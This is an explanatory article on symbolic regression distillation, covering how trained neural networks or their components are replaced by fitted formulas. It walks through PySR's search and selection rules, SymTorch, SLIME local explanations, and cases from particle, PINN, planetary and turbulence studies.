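# Symbolic regression distillation: replacing trained neural networks with formulas

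## What it means to replace a network with a formula

Symbolic distillation turns a trained neural network, or one part of it, into a short mathematical formula. A researcher records the network's inputs and outputs, then runs a computer search for an expression that reproduces the outputs from the inputs. The method developed in physics and astronomy, where people already write much of what they know as equations. Researchers now also use it to study how neural networks work.

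Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, give a clear case. They simulated small groups of particles that attract one another by an inverse-square force, as gravity does: at twice the distance the force falls to a quarter. They then trained a network to predict each particle's acceleration from the state of the whole group, and gave it no information about forces. One component of the network takes in two particles at a time and outputs three numbers, which the network adds up over all the other particles before it computes an acceleration. This component is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers with a simple nonlinear function between them, and it has more than 90,000 adjustable weights. The group recorded its inputs and one of its outputs for a sample of particle pairs and ran a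 formula search on the record. The search returned

(0.021 Δx − 0.077 Δy) · m₂ / r³

Here m₂ is the mass of the other particle, Δx and Δy are the separations along two axes, and r is the distance between the particles. Dividing a separation by r gives a direction, which leaves r² in the denominator, as in an inverse-square law. The particle's own mass does not appear, as expected for an acceleration under this force.

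### Formulas as trees

Ordinary regression starts from a form chosen in advance, such as a straight line, and fits only its constants. Symbolic regression searches over the form as well. The researcher supplies the input variables and a list of operators (plus, times, sine and so on), and the program combines these with constants into expressions, searching for a short one that fits the data well.

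The list of operators limits which formulas a search can find. Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, define the search space as every function composed from the supplied pieces, so a law that needs a missing piece can only be approximated. Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, removed sine and cosine from the list and ran their program on a pendulum. It returned an expression with the square and fourth power of the angle, as in the first terms of the standard series for cosine.

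Programs usually store a formula as an expression tree, with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends. The inverse-square formula a·m/r² looks like this:

```
          ÷
        /   \
       ×     ^
      / \   / \
     a   m r   2
```

One reads the tree from the bottom up, multiplying a by m, raising r to the power 2, and dividing the first result by the second. A formula's complexity measures its size, usually by counting the nodes in its tree. This tree has three operators (÷, ×, ^), two variables (m and r) and two constants (a and 2), so its complexity is 7. PySR, an open-source symbolic regression program, uses the node count by default but lets users change the measure, because a function that looks exotic in one field is common in another (Cranmer 2023, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*).

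Accuracy alone is not enough to choose a formula, because a polynomial with enough terms passes through any finite set of points but can be badly wrong between them. Programs therefore return a Pareto front, the list of formulas for which no other formula is both simpler and more accurate. These are some of the entries that Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues obtained from a two-dimensional version of the inverse-square simulation. Their complexity measure gives powers, exponentials and logarithms three times the weight of other operators.

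| Complexity | Formula | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0148 | 1570 |
| 8 | −184 Δy / r² | 914 |
| 12 | −142 m₂ Δy / r³ | 160 |
| 16 | (31.6 Δx − 152 m₂ Δy) / r³ | 69 |
| 20 | (6.07 + 19.9 m₂ Δx − 154 m₂ Δy) / r³ | 18.4 |
| 22 | 0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3 m₂ Δx − 153 m₂ Δy) / r³ | 18.0 |

The correct dependence on distance and mass already appears at complexity 12, the second direction is properly included at 20, and going to 22 barely improves the fit. Choosing one row requires another rule, such as a score that measures how much the error drops for each added unit of complexity.

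### Why the search is hard

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. With eight building blocks, each extra node multiplies the number of ways to fill a list of nodes by eight. Many of these lists are invalid or duplicate other formulas, but the growth is still exponential. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) generated every formula in one variable from eight building blocks, up to ten nodes. This produced 5.2 million valid formulas, but only 134,234 distinct functions after merging duplicates such as x + a and a + x. According to *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025), a full run at that size takes about 200 hours of processor time, and even a far larger computer would extend the search by no more than about one node.

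Many laws are longer than that. The AI Feynman benchmark, a standard set of physics equations for testing these programs, includes one with 40 nodes. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, calculate that even if the shape of this equation's tree were known, there would be about 1.4 × 10³² ways to label its nodes.

Virgolin and Pissis proved that symbolic regression is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. They consider formulas that use only addition, and a single data point whose inputs are whole numbers and whose output is a target total. A formula that fits this point exactly is a way of adding up those numbers, with repeats allowed, to reach the total, and computer scientists already knew that finding such a sum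 is NP-hard.

The proof concerns the worst case, and physical laws are usually easier to recover. Ibata and colleagues recovered all 120 equations of the benchmark from noise-free data, using a neural network that detects how an equation splits into smaller ones. But most programs search by random variation and can miss a short formula. Desmond reports a test on points from the bell curve, which can be written with seven nodes. He and his colleagues compared five programs with their exhaustive search, and only one of the five found the bell curve, in a version with eleven nodes.

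### The law, the network and the formula

Symbolic distillation is symbolic regression applied to the inputs and outputs of a trained network or one of its components. The search therefore fits values computed by the network, which reflect the world only indirectly. This involves three distinct functions: the target law that generated the data (where such a law exists), the function the network learned from the data, and the distilled formula that the search fitted to the network. Errors can arise in training, if the network doesn't learn the law accurately, or in the search, if the formula doesn't match the network.

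An invented example shows how far they can drift. Suppose the target law is y = sin x, and a researcher has measurements only for x between 0 and 0.5, where the sine curve is almost straight. Many functions pass close to these points. Which of them a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the built-in preference of an architecture or training method for some functions over others. A network made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type whose output consists of straight pieces, carries on in a straight line beyond its data. It might behave like this:

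| x | Target law, sin x | Network | Formula 0.975x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.199 | 0.196 | 0.195 |
| 0.5 | 0.479 | 0.486 | 0.488 |
| 3.0 | 0.141 | 2.910 | 2.925 |

A search over the network's outputs between 0 and 0.5 would put three formulas on the Pareto front: x with one node, sin x with two and 0.975x with three, each closer to the network than the one before. The formula 0.975x fits the network very well even at x = 3, outside the fitted range, but its value there is about twenty times that of the true law, sin x. At the same point, sin x differs from the network by almost 2.8. More queries to the network could not show that sin x is the right formula, but a single new measurement at x = 3 would.

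Schmidt and Lipson ran into the same problem without using a neural network. When they gave their program data from only slow, small swings of a double pendulum, it found small-angle approximations. Once they added data from fast, chaotic motion, it found the exact energy law.

A formula can also predict better than the network it replaces because it differs from that network. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) simulated one trajectory of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. They turned the trajectory into high-dimensional data, trained a network on it and distilled the MLP inside into formulas. These formulas were not the Lorenz equations, partly because the network had learned the system in arbitrary coordinates and partly because the MLP had learned it imperfectly. The network predicted best on the training trajectory, but the formulas had much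 lower average error on 200 new trajectories. Tan and colleagues suspect that the MLP had overfitted to the one trajectory it was trained on.

Exact recovery, the strictest kind of match between formula and law, means that the distilled formula has the same algebraic form as the target law, up to fitted constants and any stated transformation. The two can still look different. The exhaustive search in Desmond's test returned the bell curve as 0.3989 · 0.6065^(x²), which matches the textbook version because 0.3989 ≈ 1/√(2π) and 0.6065 ≈ 1/√e. For this reason, benchmarks use computer algebra to check for exact recovery. *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025) describes a rule that counts a formula as correct if its difference from the true expression, or its ratio to it, simplifies to a constant.

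The "stated transformation" matters especially for networks. The formula from the particle simulation mixes Δx and Δy, so its ratio to any single component of the true force is not constant, and the benchmark rule would reject it. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues count it as a success because they had said beforehand that they would accept any fixed linear mixture of the force components. Without a transformation stated in advance, almost any formula could count as "recovered up to a transformation".

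### A whole network, one component, or one neighbourhood

In the particle example, the researcher distils one component into a formula that describes what it computes, and can then put the formula in the component's place without changing the rest of the network. SymTorch, software released by Tan and colleagues, automates this for networks written in the PyTorch programming library. It can then continue training the remaining parts to compensate for the formula's errors. A formula may also run faster than the layers it replaces.

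Distilling a whole network is simpler to set up because it requires only the network's inputs and final outputs, but it works only when the full function is short enough to find. Tan and colleagues did this with small networks that predict, for example, the temperature along a heated rod. They trained each network on ten data points, with a penalty for violating the known physical equation, and symbolic regression on the network's outputs recovered the exact solution.

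A third option describes the network's behaviour only near one input. The technique, called SLIME, takes the real data points nearest that input, adds random points around it, runs the network on all of them and fits a formula to the results, with more weight on random points closer to the input. The formula might explain the network's prediction for that input, but it may be wrong a short distance away.

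### From Eureqa to graph networks

Programs that look for equations in data date from the 1970s and 1980s. BACON used rules of thumb to rediscover simple physical laws from idealised data. John Koza later popularised genetic programming, which evolves expression trees by random change and selection. Schmidt and Lipson brought the idea wide attention in 2009 with the program that became Eureqa. They filmed oscillators on an air track and swinging pendulums, and the program returned about ten candidate equations for each system, including the energy laws. On 32 processor cores, the search took from a few minutes for the simplest system to 30 hours for the double pendulum.

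Schmidt and Lipson described their program as having no prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, disputed this and argued that physical assumptions were built into the measure of fit. Schmidt and Lipson's results show at least that the choice of variables affects what the program finds. With positions alone it found the geometry of the motion, with velocities added it found energy laws, and with accelerations it found equations of motion.

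"Distilling" in their title refers to data. Ten years later, Cranmer, Xu and colleagues moved from data to networks in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019). They trained a graph network on simulated bodies. This is the kind of network in the opening example, which computes a message for each pair of objects and sums the messages. They then ran Eureqa on the message component. For a force that falls off as 1/r, they obtained (0.46 m₂Δy − 1.55 m₂Δx)/r², a mixture of the true force components. The 2020 paper extended this to more forces and to energies, and then to a simulation of dark matter, where nobody knew the formula in advance. The dark matter result did the most to make the method known, because the formula predicted new kinds of data better than the network it came from.

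### Two aims, two tests

People distil networks into formulas either to discover something about the world, using the network as a tool, or to understand the network itself. The same formula can succeed for one purpose and fail for the other.

When the goal is discovery, researchers judge the formula against the system being studied, so it may disagree with the network. If they already know the law, as in a simulation, they check whether the formula recovers it exactly. If nobody knows the law, the formula has to predict new measurements, preferably out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike those used in training. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues refit the constants of their formulas to the original data after distillation, deliberately moving the formulas away from the network.

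That refit would spoil the result if the goal is to understand the network. The formula has to reproduce the network's outputs, including its mistakes, on inputs that the search did not use, and the network should behave as before when the formula replaces one of its components. In the sine example, sin x would describe the network incorrectly. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) touches on the same issue when it discusses whether an explanation should cover only the model or also the process behind the data. It advises studying the process first, but does not endorse the common view that an explanation of the process is the ground truth for an explanation of the model.

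Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that a formula can be useful under the second test even when it is wrong as physics. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted positions accurately even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of force vectors and ran symbolic regression on its force predictions. The resulting formulas bore no resemblance to Newton's law and changed with the sample of data, which suggests that the network predicts orbits by piecemeal rules. This evidence is indirect, because the formulas describe the network after the extra training on forces. The failure to recover Newton's law does not seem to come from a shortage of data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, points out that it persisted with training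 sets of up to 20 billion tokens, the units in which a transformer reads its data.

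## How a formula is fitted to a trained network

The fitting procedure, which Cranmer and colleagues described in 2020, is the same for both aims. The researcher records a component's inputs and outputs, chooses which variables and operators a formula may use, runs the search, and then picks a formula from the Pareto front to replace the component. The researcher may also refit the formula's constants on the original data, retrain the rest of the network around the formula, or do both.

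Tan and colleagues applied these steps to a graph network they had trained on simulated particles moving in a plane under an inverse-square force. They distilled its edge function, which computes the messages. Each message consists of two numbers.

### Recording inputs and outputs

The inputs of a component deep inside a network are the outputs of earlier layers, so values that a researcher makes up may never occur in practice. Researchers therefore usually run real data through the whole network and record the component's inputs and outputs. PyTorch supports this with "forward hooks", functions that run every time a chosen layer produces an output. SymTorch attaches a hook to the component, runs the network once in evaluation mode, stores the inputs and outputs, and removes the hook. Some networks switch off units at random during training, so without evaluation mode the same input would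 give a different output each time. SymTorch keeps the stored data, so a second search with other settings doesn't have to run the network again.

A few thousand examples are usually enough to fit a formula. Tan and colleagues used 5,000, chosen at random. PySR prints a warning when a user supplies more than 10,000, because extra examples slow the search and rarely help it find the right form unless the data are very noisy.

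A component usually has several outputs, but an expression tree has a single top node and so produces only one number. SymTorch therefore runs a separate search for each output. The searches don't share results, so if two outputs both depend on 1/r³, each search has to find 1/r³ separately. The amount of computation also grows in proportion to the number of outputs, which is a problem for a graph network with messages of 100 numbers. Researchers usually limit the work to the outputs that matter. Cranmer and colleagues recorded only the most significant message number, and Tan and colleagues searched the two most important ones.

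### Choosing variables and operators

Tan and colleagues gave the search the masses and charges of the two particles, along with their precomputed separations Δx and Δy and distance r, instead of their raw coordinates. This makes the target formula much shorter. The search could use addition, subtraction, multiplication, reciprocals, exponentials and logarithms. Each exponential or logarithm added 3 to a formula's complexity, everything else added 1, and the total could not exceed 25.

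With r as an input variable, r³ can be written as r × r × r, which has a complexity of 5. With only the raw coordinates, the search would first have to build r² as (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₂) + (y₁ − y₂)(y₁ − y₂), which has a complexity of 15. Raising this to the power 3/2 with a logarithm and an exponential would bring the total to 23. The complexity of the complete force formula would rise from 18 to 40, far above the limit.

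These variables also bring in assumptions. Supplying the distance r makes it easier to find forces that depend on distance and harder to find anything else. Tan and colleagues added 0.01 to r because the simulator that generated their data did the same, an adjustment nobody could make for an unknown law. Cranmer and colleagues supplied the raw coordinates as well as the simplified variables, which allows more kinds of formula but gives the search more variables to try.

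SymTorch's *API Reference* describes an option for supplying transformations as a list of functions. The software applies them before the search and again whenever the finished formula runs inside the network.

The operators also need to be chosen with care. SymTorch starts with addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sine and exponentials, and assigns sine and exponentials a complexity of 3 each. Users can also restrict what goes inside an operator. For their physics-informed networks, such as the heated-rod example, Tan and colleagues prohibited sines inside sines and exponentials inside exponentials, because such nested functions can fit almost any curve and seldom mean anything.

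PySR's *API Reference* also describes a check on physical units. If the user specifies the inputs' units, PySR adds a large penalty to any formula that violates dimensional analysis, for example by adding a length to a mass. It can leave the output's units unspecified, which suits a network's internal outputs because they have no natural units.

### How PySR searches

PySR uses genetic programming, by default with 31 populations of 27 formulas each. The populations evolve mostly independently, so one mediocre formula that does well early is less likely to take over the whole search.

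Within a population, the program repeatedly holds tournaments. It draws 15 formulas at random and ranks them by fitness, which combines accuracy with complexity. The best formula wins with probability 0.982. If it doesn't win, the next best gets the same chance, and so on down the list. The program then copies the winner and changes the copy.

Most changes are mutations, which alter one formula at random. A mutation may add or delete a node, replace one operator or variable with another, or shift a constant slightly. With the default settings, about half of mutations are tree rotations, which change how the operations nest, for example by turning (a + b) × c into a + (b × c). About 29% add a node.

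About one in 40 changes is a crossover, in which two formulas swap branches. If one formula is m₂ × r and another is (Δx + Δy)/r³ + 0.08, swapping r for the fraction turns the first into m₂(Δx + Δy)/r³. The program can reject a changed formula, with a probability that depends on its fitness. An accepted formula replaces the oldest member of the population, so even a good formula has to keep winning tournaments to leave descendants.

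By default, PySR counts the formulas it has encountered at each complexity and makes tournaments harder to win for formulas whose complexity is already common, instead of applying a fixed penalty on length. This keeps both short and long formulas in the search, which is necessary to fill in the whole Pareto front. Rewarding only accuracy would fill the search with long formulas, while a heavy penalty on length would fill it with short ones.

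After each round of tournaments, PySR simplifies some formulas, for instance by turning x + x + x into 3x, and improves the constants. Fitting the constants is essential because a formula with the right form but the wrong constants can lose to cruder formulas whose constants happen to be good. If the correct expression is −154 m₂Δy/r³, for example, then the formula m₂Δy/r³ predicts very badly. Random mutation would take a long time to change its constant from 1 to −154, so PySR uses a numerical optimiser that adjusts all the constants of a formula together to reduce the error. This takes many evaluations, so by default each formula has only a 14% chance of being optimised in each round.

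PySR also keeps a "hall of fame" with the most accurate formula found so far at each complexity. At the end of each round, formulas from the hall of fame replace about 6% of each population, or one or two formulas out of 27. Very few formulas migrate directly between populations. After the last round, PySR takes the Pareto front from the hall of fame.

Since all of this is random, the search can find the right function and still miss its shortest form. SymTorch's *SymbolicModel Demo* includes a search on the exact function x₀² + 3 sin x₄ − 4, without any network. After 50 rounds, PySR returned

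x₀ · x₀ + sin x₄ + sin x₄ + sin x₄ − 4

This formula is correct, but its complexity is 21 under the demo's settings. Writing 3 · sin x₄ would have reduced it to 14. The front contained no formula with that complexity, and the nearest simpler one, at 11, fitted much worse.

### Picking one formula

The selection score compares each formula with the one before it on the Pareto front:

score = ln(previous loss / current loss) / (current complexity − previous complexity)

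"Loss" here means the formula's error on the recorded data. The logarithm makes the score depend on ratios, so halving a small error counts as much as halving a large one. Tan and colleagues published the front for one of the two message numbers of their inverse-square network. The last five formulas are below, with scores calculated from the published losses. *a* is a small fitted constant that differs from row to row.

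| Complexity | Formula | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | a Δx / r³ + 0.08 | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | a m₂ Δx / r³ + 0.08 | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | a m₂ (Δx + Δy) / r³ + 0.08 | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | a m₂ (Δx + 0.59 Δy) / r³ + 0.08 | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | a (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59 Δy) / r³ + 0.08 | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

Going from complexity 16 to 18 divides the loss by 2.03. The natural logarithm of 2.03 is 0.709, and dividing it by the two added units of complexity gives a score of 0.354. The step from 14 to 16 divides the loss by 1.97, for a score of 0.340. The last step, to 20, barely changes the loss and has a score of 0.012.

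The formula at complexity 18 has the top score and the expected form, a mixture of the two inverse-square force components. But if its loss had been just 3% higher, the formula at complexity 16 would have had the top score. That formula gives Δx and Δy equal weight, which is the wrong mixture for this network.

PySR's current default rule avoids this near-tie. It first discards every formula whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest on the front, then compares the scores of the rest. The lowest loss here is 0.0125, so the limit is 0.01875. This excludes the formula at 16 and leaves only those at 18 and 20 to compare. Users can also have PySR choose the formula with the highest score without this filter, or the one with the lowest loss, which is nearly always the longest.

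The score can only choose among formulas that describe the network. The SymTorch demo shows this by training a small network on 8,000 noisy samples of the same function, x₀² + 3 sin x₄ − 4, and distilling the network with the same search settings. The chosen formula in one run was

x₀ sin x₀ + 2.64 sin x₄ − 3.76

All the training data lie between 0 and 1, where sin x₀ is fairly close to x₀, so the first term resembles x₀². The formula clearly differs from the law, with a coefficient of 2.64 instead of 3. The most likely cause is the network's imperfect training, because the search on the exact function had recovered the law.

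### Putting the formula into the network

SymTorch can replace a component of a working PyTorch model with the chosen formulas in one command. The software then computes the variables the formulas need and evaluates one formula for each output. Users can choose a formula of a particular complexity for each output or accept PySR's choice. A second command restores the original component.

In the demo, swapping in a shorter formula of complexity 14 changed the network's first three predictions from −1.62, −2.06 and −1.17 to −1.70, −2.07 and −1.11. The user can judge whether the formula can replace the component by comparing predictions this way over many inputs.

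Errors can build up when formulas replace several components at once. In a graph network, the node function receives the sum of many messages. Its formula is fitted to sums of messages from the original edge function, but once a formula replaces the edge function too, the messages change slightly, and the differences add up over all the neighbours. Cranmer and colleagues therefore substituted formulas for the components and then refitted all the constants together on the original training data, leaving the algebraic forms unchanged.

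SymTorch can instead keep the formula fixed and train the rest of the network further. The formula is differentiable, so gradients can pass through it to the layers before it. In the Lorenz experiment described earlier, Tan and colleagues retrained the layer that feeds the formulas, and the mean squared error on later points of the training trajectory fell from 15.7 to 12.7, still above the original network's 8.2. Retraining also changes the other layers, so the result is no longer the network that the researcher set out to explain.

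Tan and colleagues ran their searches on a laptop-class processor, a 14-core Apple M4 Max. Distilling the edge function took about 10 minutes, with 7,000 rounds of evolution. The Lorenz component took 5 to 10 minutes, and each physics-informed network took about 5. These components are small and have few outputs. Each output needs its own search, so components with more outputs take longer.

After the swap, SymTorch removes the original component from the computation. A hook that only overwrote the component's output would leave the original running and save no time or memory. In the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, Tan and colleagues attribute the method's limited use so far to engineering obstacles, including moving data between the GPU that runs the network and the CPU that runs the search.

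### Formulas for one neighbourhood

Some components are too complicated for any short formula to describe for all inputs. The alternative is SLIME, the local method described earlier, which Kei Sen Fong and Mehul Motani introduced in 2025. It extends LIME, a 2016 method that explains a prediction by making small random changes to the input and fitting a linear model to the resulting outputs.

If f is the network, s the formula and x* the input of interest, SLIME looks for the s that minimises

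Σ w(z) · [f(z) − s(z)]² + M · Σ [f(z) − s(z)]²

where the first sum runs over the random points and the second over the real data points nearest to x*. The weight w(z) = exp(−‖x* − z‖²/σ²) shrinks quickly as a random point gets further from x*. M sets how much the real points count, and SymTorch uses 1 by default. The spread of the random points, σ², is half the variance of the real neighbours. The number of neighbours therefore controls the size of the region that the formula describes: more neighbours reach further out and widen the spread.

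SymTorch's tutorial *SupraLocal Interpretable Model Agnostic Explanations (SLIME)* applies this to a network that separates two interleaved spirals of points with 99.75% accuracy. Around one chosen point, PySR selected a formula that assigns class 1 wherever (0.049 cos x₁ + 0.540) · x₀ is greater than 2.907. A simpler formula on the same front assigns class 1 wherever x₀ is greater than 5.84, with a loss of 0.00000004. PySR selected the longer formula because it matched every sampled point, which made its loss exactly zero and its score infinite. The default rule's limit of 1.5 times the lowest loss was therefore also zero, which excluded every other formula. A person looking for an explanation would probably prefer the simple threshold.

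Tan and colleagues compared SLIME with LIME on eight tabular datasets, six for classification and two for regression. They trained an MLP on each dataset and picked five inputs at random. Around each input, they used both methods to fit models of the network, then tested these models on 500 new points from the same neighbourhood.

SLIME had a lower error than LIME at all ten inputs from the two regression datasets. Averaged over each dataset's five inputs, its mean squared error was about 40 times lower than LIME's on California housing prices and about 25 times lower on concrete strength.

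Part of this gap may come from how Tan and colleagues ran LIME. They used its standard software with default settings, while SLIME drew its samples from almost the same neighbourhood as the test points. At nine of the ten inputs, LIME's R² was negative, so it predicted worse than a constant equal to the average output. A linear model fitted to the same neighbourhood by least squares should do at least about as well as that constant, because a constant is a special case of a linear model. This suggests that LIME was fitting a different, probably wider region. SLIME's R² was also negative at four of the ten inputs, so its formulas did not always capture how the network varied nearby.

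For classification, the researchers measured the match at the input itself with KL divergence, which is zero when the formula and the network give identical class probabilities. SLIME was closer at 27 of the 30 inputs, LIME was closer at one, and the two tied at the rest. They also measured cross-entropy over the whole neighbourhood, where lower is again better, and here SLIME did worse at four inputs. One was in the German Credit dataset, and the other three were in Adult, a census dataset that has 108 input columns after preparation and is the largest of the eight:

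| Adult input | KL at the input, LIME | KL at the input, SLIME | Cross-entropy nearby, LIME | Cross-entropy nearby, SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4116 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 11317 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.17 | 1.69 |
| 11038 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 184 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| 30797 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 1.17 | 15.94 |

At input 184, LIME was almost perfect and SLIME was clearly worse. At input 30797, SLIME's formula agreed with the network at the input but failed badly around it, where a local explanation needs to be accurate. One possible reason is that the formulas' outputs aren't limited to between 0 and 1, as probabilities must be, and cross-entropy loss is very high for confident wrong answers. Tan and colleagues conclude that SLIME consistently outperforms LIME. This is true for most inputs, but the claim is too strong for the Adult dataset.

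Some of the formulas are much easier to read than others. For one housing district SLIME returned −0.36x₂ + 1.43x₀/x₅. In the dataset's usual column order, x₀ is median income, x₂ the average number of rooms and x₅ the average number of people per household. This formula is short, but it is one of those with a negative R². All five housing formulas contain the reciprocal of household size, and three contain income divided by household size, a pattern that a reader could recognise and check.

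The formulas for classification are often much harder to read. The one for the first Adult input in the table is

1 / (x₂₄ + (x₃₃ + x₂₅)(x₃₈ + 32.90(x₄₈ + x₄₇ − 1.03(x₂₄ + x₄₉)(x₁₁ + x₆₁))) + 1.06)

One formula uses nine columns and has brackets nested four deep. A formula for one person in a diabetes dataset takes the sine of x₅, which is body mass index in the usual column order, and there is no apparent medical reason to do this. Tan and colleagues call the formulas interpretable but did not test whether people understand them better than LIME's list of weights.

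Symbolic regression and piecewise linear models are both alternatives to LIME's linear models. *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* (2026) attributes LIME's unfaithful and unstable explanations partly to its assumption that each feature has a linear effect throughout the neighbourhood. It proposes piecewise linear models, which can follow changes in the network's slope while each piece remains as easy to read as an ordinary linear model.

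## What the network adds to fitting the data directly

Symbolic regression needs only inputs and outputs, so a researcher could run it on the original data and skip the network. Training a network takes time and adds a source of error. The network contains no information beyond its training data and the assumptions the researcher built into its architecture and training. It is still worth training when those assumptions are useful or when it makes the search easier. A network can split one large search into small ones, supply values that nobody measured, and smooth out noise.

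### Splitting one search into two

Cranmer and colleagues explain the first of these benefits with an invented law. The output z depends on a series of 100 time steps, each described by five numbers. At each step, a function g turns the five numbers into one, exp(x₃) + cos(2x₁). The law adds up the 100 results and applies a second function f, which squares the total:

z = f(Σ g(x))

Suppose a search has to go through a billion candidates to find f and another billion to find g. The data contain z but not the values of g, so a direct search has to test the two functions as a pair, which makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ combinations. A network with the same structure uses one MLP for g and another for f, and training fits both together. The researcher can then record each MLP's inputs and outputs and search for the two formulas separately, testing 2 × 10⁹ candidates in total. At a million candidates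 per second, the joint search would take about 32,000 years and the separate searches about 33 minutes.

This works only if the researcher already knows that the answer is a function of a sum. Training finds f and g but doesn't discover the sum. Physicists often know this in advance because forces add. The graph network in the opening example has the sum built in. Tan and colleagues warn that a network without such constraints may spread one function over several components, so that no single component has a short formula.

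Cranmer and colleagues also tested what happens without the network. They gave Eureqa the raw features of all the particles in a six-body simulation with an inverse-square force, and searched for the acceleration of particle 2 along the x axis. Even after the search had converged, every formula fitted poorly. One of them was

0.426 / (367y₄ − 1470) + 2.88 × 10⁵ x₁ / (2080y₄ + 446y₄²) − 5.98 × 10⁻⁵ x₆ − 109x₁

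The subscripts are particle numbers. The formula contains neither the masses nor the position of particle 2. Without that position, it cannot depend on the distance between particle 2 and any other particle. The correct formula is a sum of five terms, one for each of the other particles, and would have 39 nodes even if all the separations and distances were supplied as variables.

The control is not entirely fair, because the search on the network's messages had precomputed separations and distances and the direct search did not. The direct search may therefore have failed partly because of the choice of variables.

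Alford, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability*, made a closer comparison on a problem with no known law. They used 113,543 simulations to learn to predict how long a three-planet system lasts before two planets come dangerously close. Their network has two stages. The first combines orbital quantities into a few new variables, each a mixture of at most two quantities, and takes their averages and standard deviations over a short simulation. The second predicts the survival time from those statistics. They ran PySR on the second stage and, for comparison, without a network.

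The distilled formulas predicted survival times more accurately than those fitted directly to the data, separated stable from unstable systems better, and extrapolated better to five-planet systems. Alford and colleagues credit this partly to the two-stage network, which in this case gave the search good variables.

### Querying where there are no data

A trained network returns an output for any input, so symbolic regression can use points that were never measured. Researchers also query networks at new points to test a function for symmetries. The extra points don't add information by themselves, because only the network's inductive bias determines how it fills the gaps between measurements. They become useful when the training included knowledge that the measurements lack.

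The physics-informed networks that Tan and colleagues distilled are an example, because their training penalises violations of a known differential equation. Where needed, further terms penalise violations of the starting conditions and of the conditions at the edges. Tan and colleagues trained three of these networks on ten data points each, to predict the temperature along a rod, the displacement of a vibrating string and the motion of a damped oscillator. They then ran each network on 5,000 random inputs and searched for a formula. These are the formulas of complexity 13, next to the true solutions with their constants worked out:

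| System | True solution | Distilled formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | sin(3.142x) · e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t) |
| Wave | sin(3.142x) · cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) · cos(2.105t) |
| Oscillator | 1.005 e^(−2t) · cos(19.900t − 0.100) | e^(−2.000t) · cos(19.625t) |

The heat and wave solutions count as exact recoveries. The heat formula gives a better estimate of the rod's diffusivity than the network does. The true value is 0.200, the formula implies 0.201, and the network learned 0.196 during training.

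Tan and colleagues also count the oscillator as a success, but its formula lacks the phase shift of 0.100. Its frequency is also too low, which partly masks the missing shift. The formula is 0.1 radians out of step with the true motion at the start, in step at about t = 0.36, and 0.175 radians out in the other direction at t = 1, where the fitted range ends. The gap keeps growing after that. The formula also gives the oscillator an initial velocity of −2, when it should start at rest.

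These results depend on knowing the governing equation in advance. For the rod, the equation, the starting temperatures and the fixed end temperatures determine everything except the diffusivity, so the ten points were needed only to estimate that one number. Someone who knew this much could solve the equation by hand. The experiment therefore shows how to supply a known equation to a formula search, which could be useful for equations that have no textbook solution.

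Tan and colleagues compared each physics-informed network with an ordinary network trained on the same ten points, and the ordinary networks predicted much worse. They did not report running symbolic regression directly on those points. Since the values were exact and the heat formula has only two constants, a direct search might also have found the formula.

### Learning a quantity nobody measured

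Symbolic regression needs examples of the quantity that the formula should compute, but sometimes only the effects of that quantity can be measured. For example, engineers usually simulate the average flow of a turbulent fluid and leave out the rapid fluctuations. This averaging creates an unknown term, the Reynolds stress, which represents the effect of the fluctuations on the average flow. A turbulence model has to estimate this term, but velocities are much easier to measure than stresses.

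A formula search could work from velocities alone, but it would have to run a flow simulation with each candidate and compare the resulting velocities with the data. Evolutionary searches often go through thousands of generations of candidates. In *A framework for learning symbolic turbulence models from indirect observation data* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues instead put a small network inside the simulation and adjusted its weights until the simulated velocities matched the data. They estimated the direction of improvement from a group of runs with slightly different weights. After training, the network's inputs and outputs provided the examples that the formula search needed to run without the flow simulation.

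Wu and colleagues tested the method on flow through a square duct, with velocities generated from an existing turbulence model so that the target law was known. In that model, four coefficients determine the Reynolds stress. Before searching for a formula, they shuffled the values of each of the network's six inputs in turn to see how much its output changed. They dropped the inputs that had little effect or duplicated another, which left one. The search took 176 minutes with that input, compared with 1,237 with all six.

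The formula for the first coefficient had the correct form, with constants within about 5% of the true ones, but the formulas for the other three were wrong. For the fourth, the search returned a multiple of √(θ + 2), where θ measures how strongly the flow is being deformed. This grows in magnitude as θ rises, while the true formula, −9.5 / (1000 + (2θ)^1.5), shrinks in magnitude.

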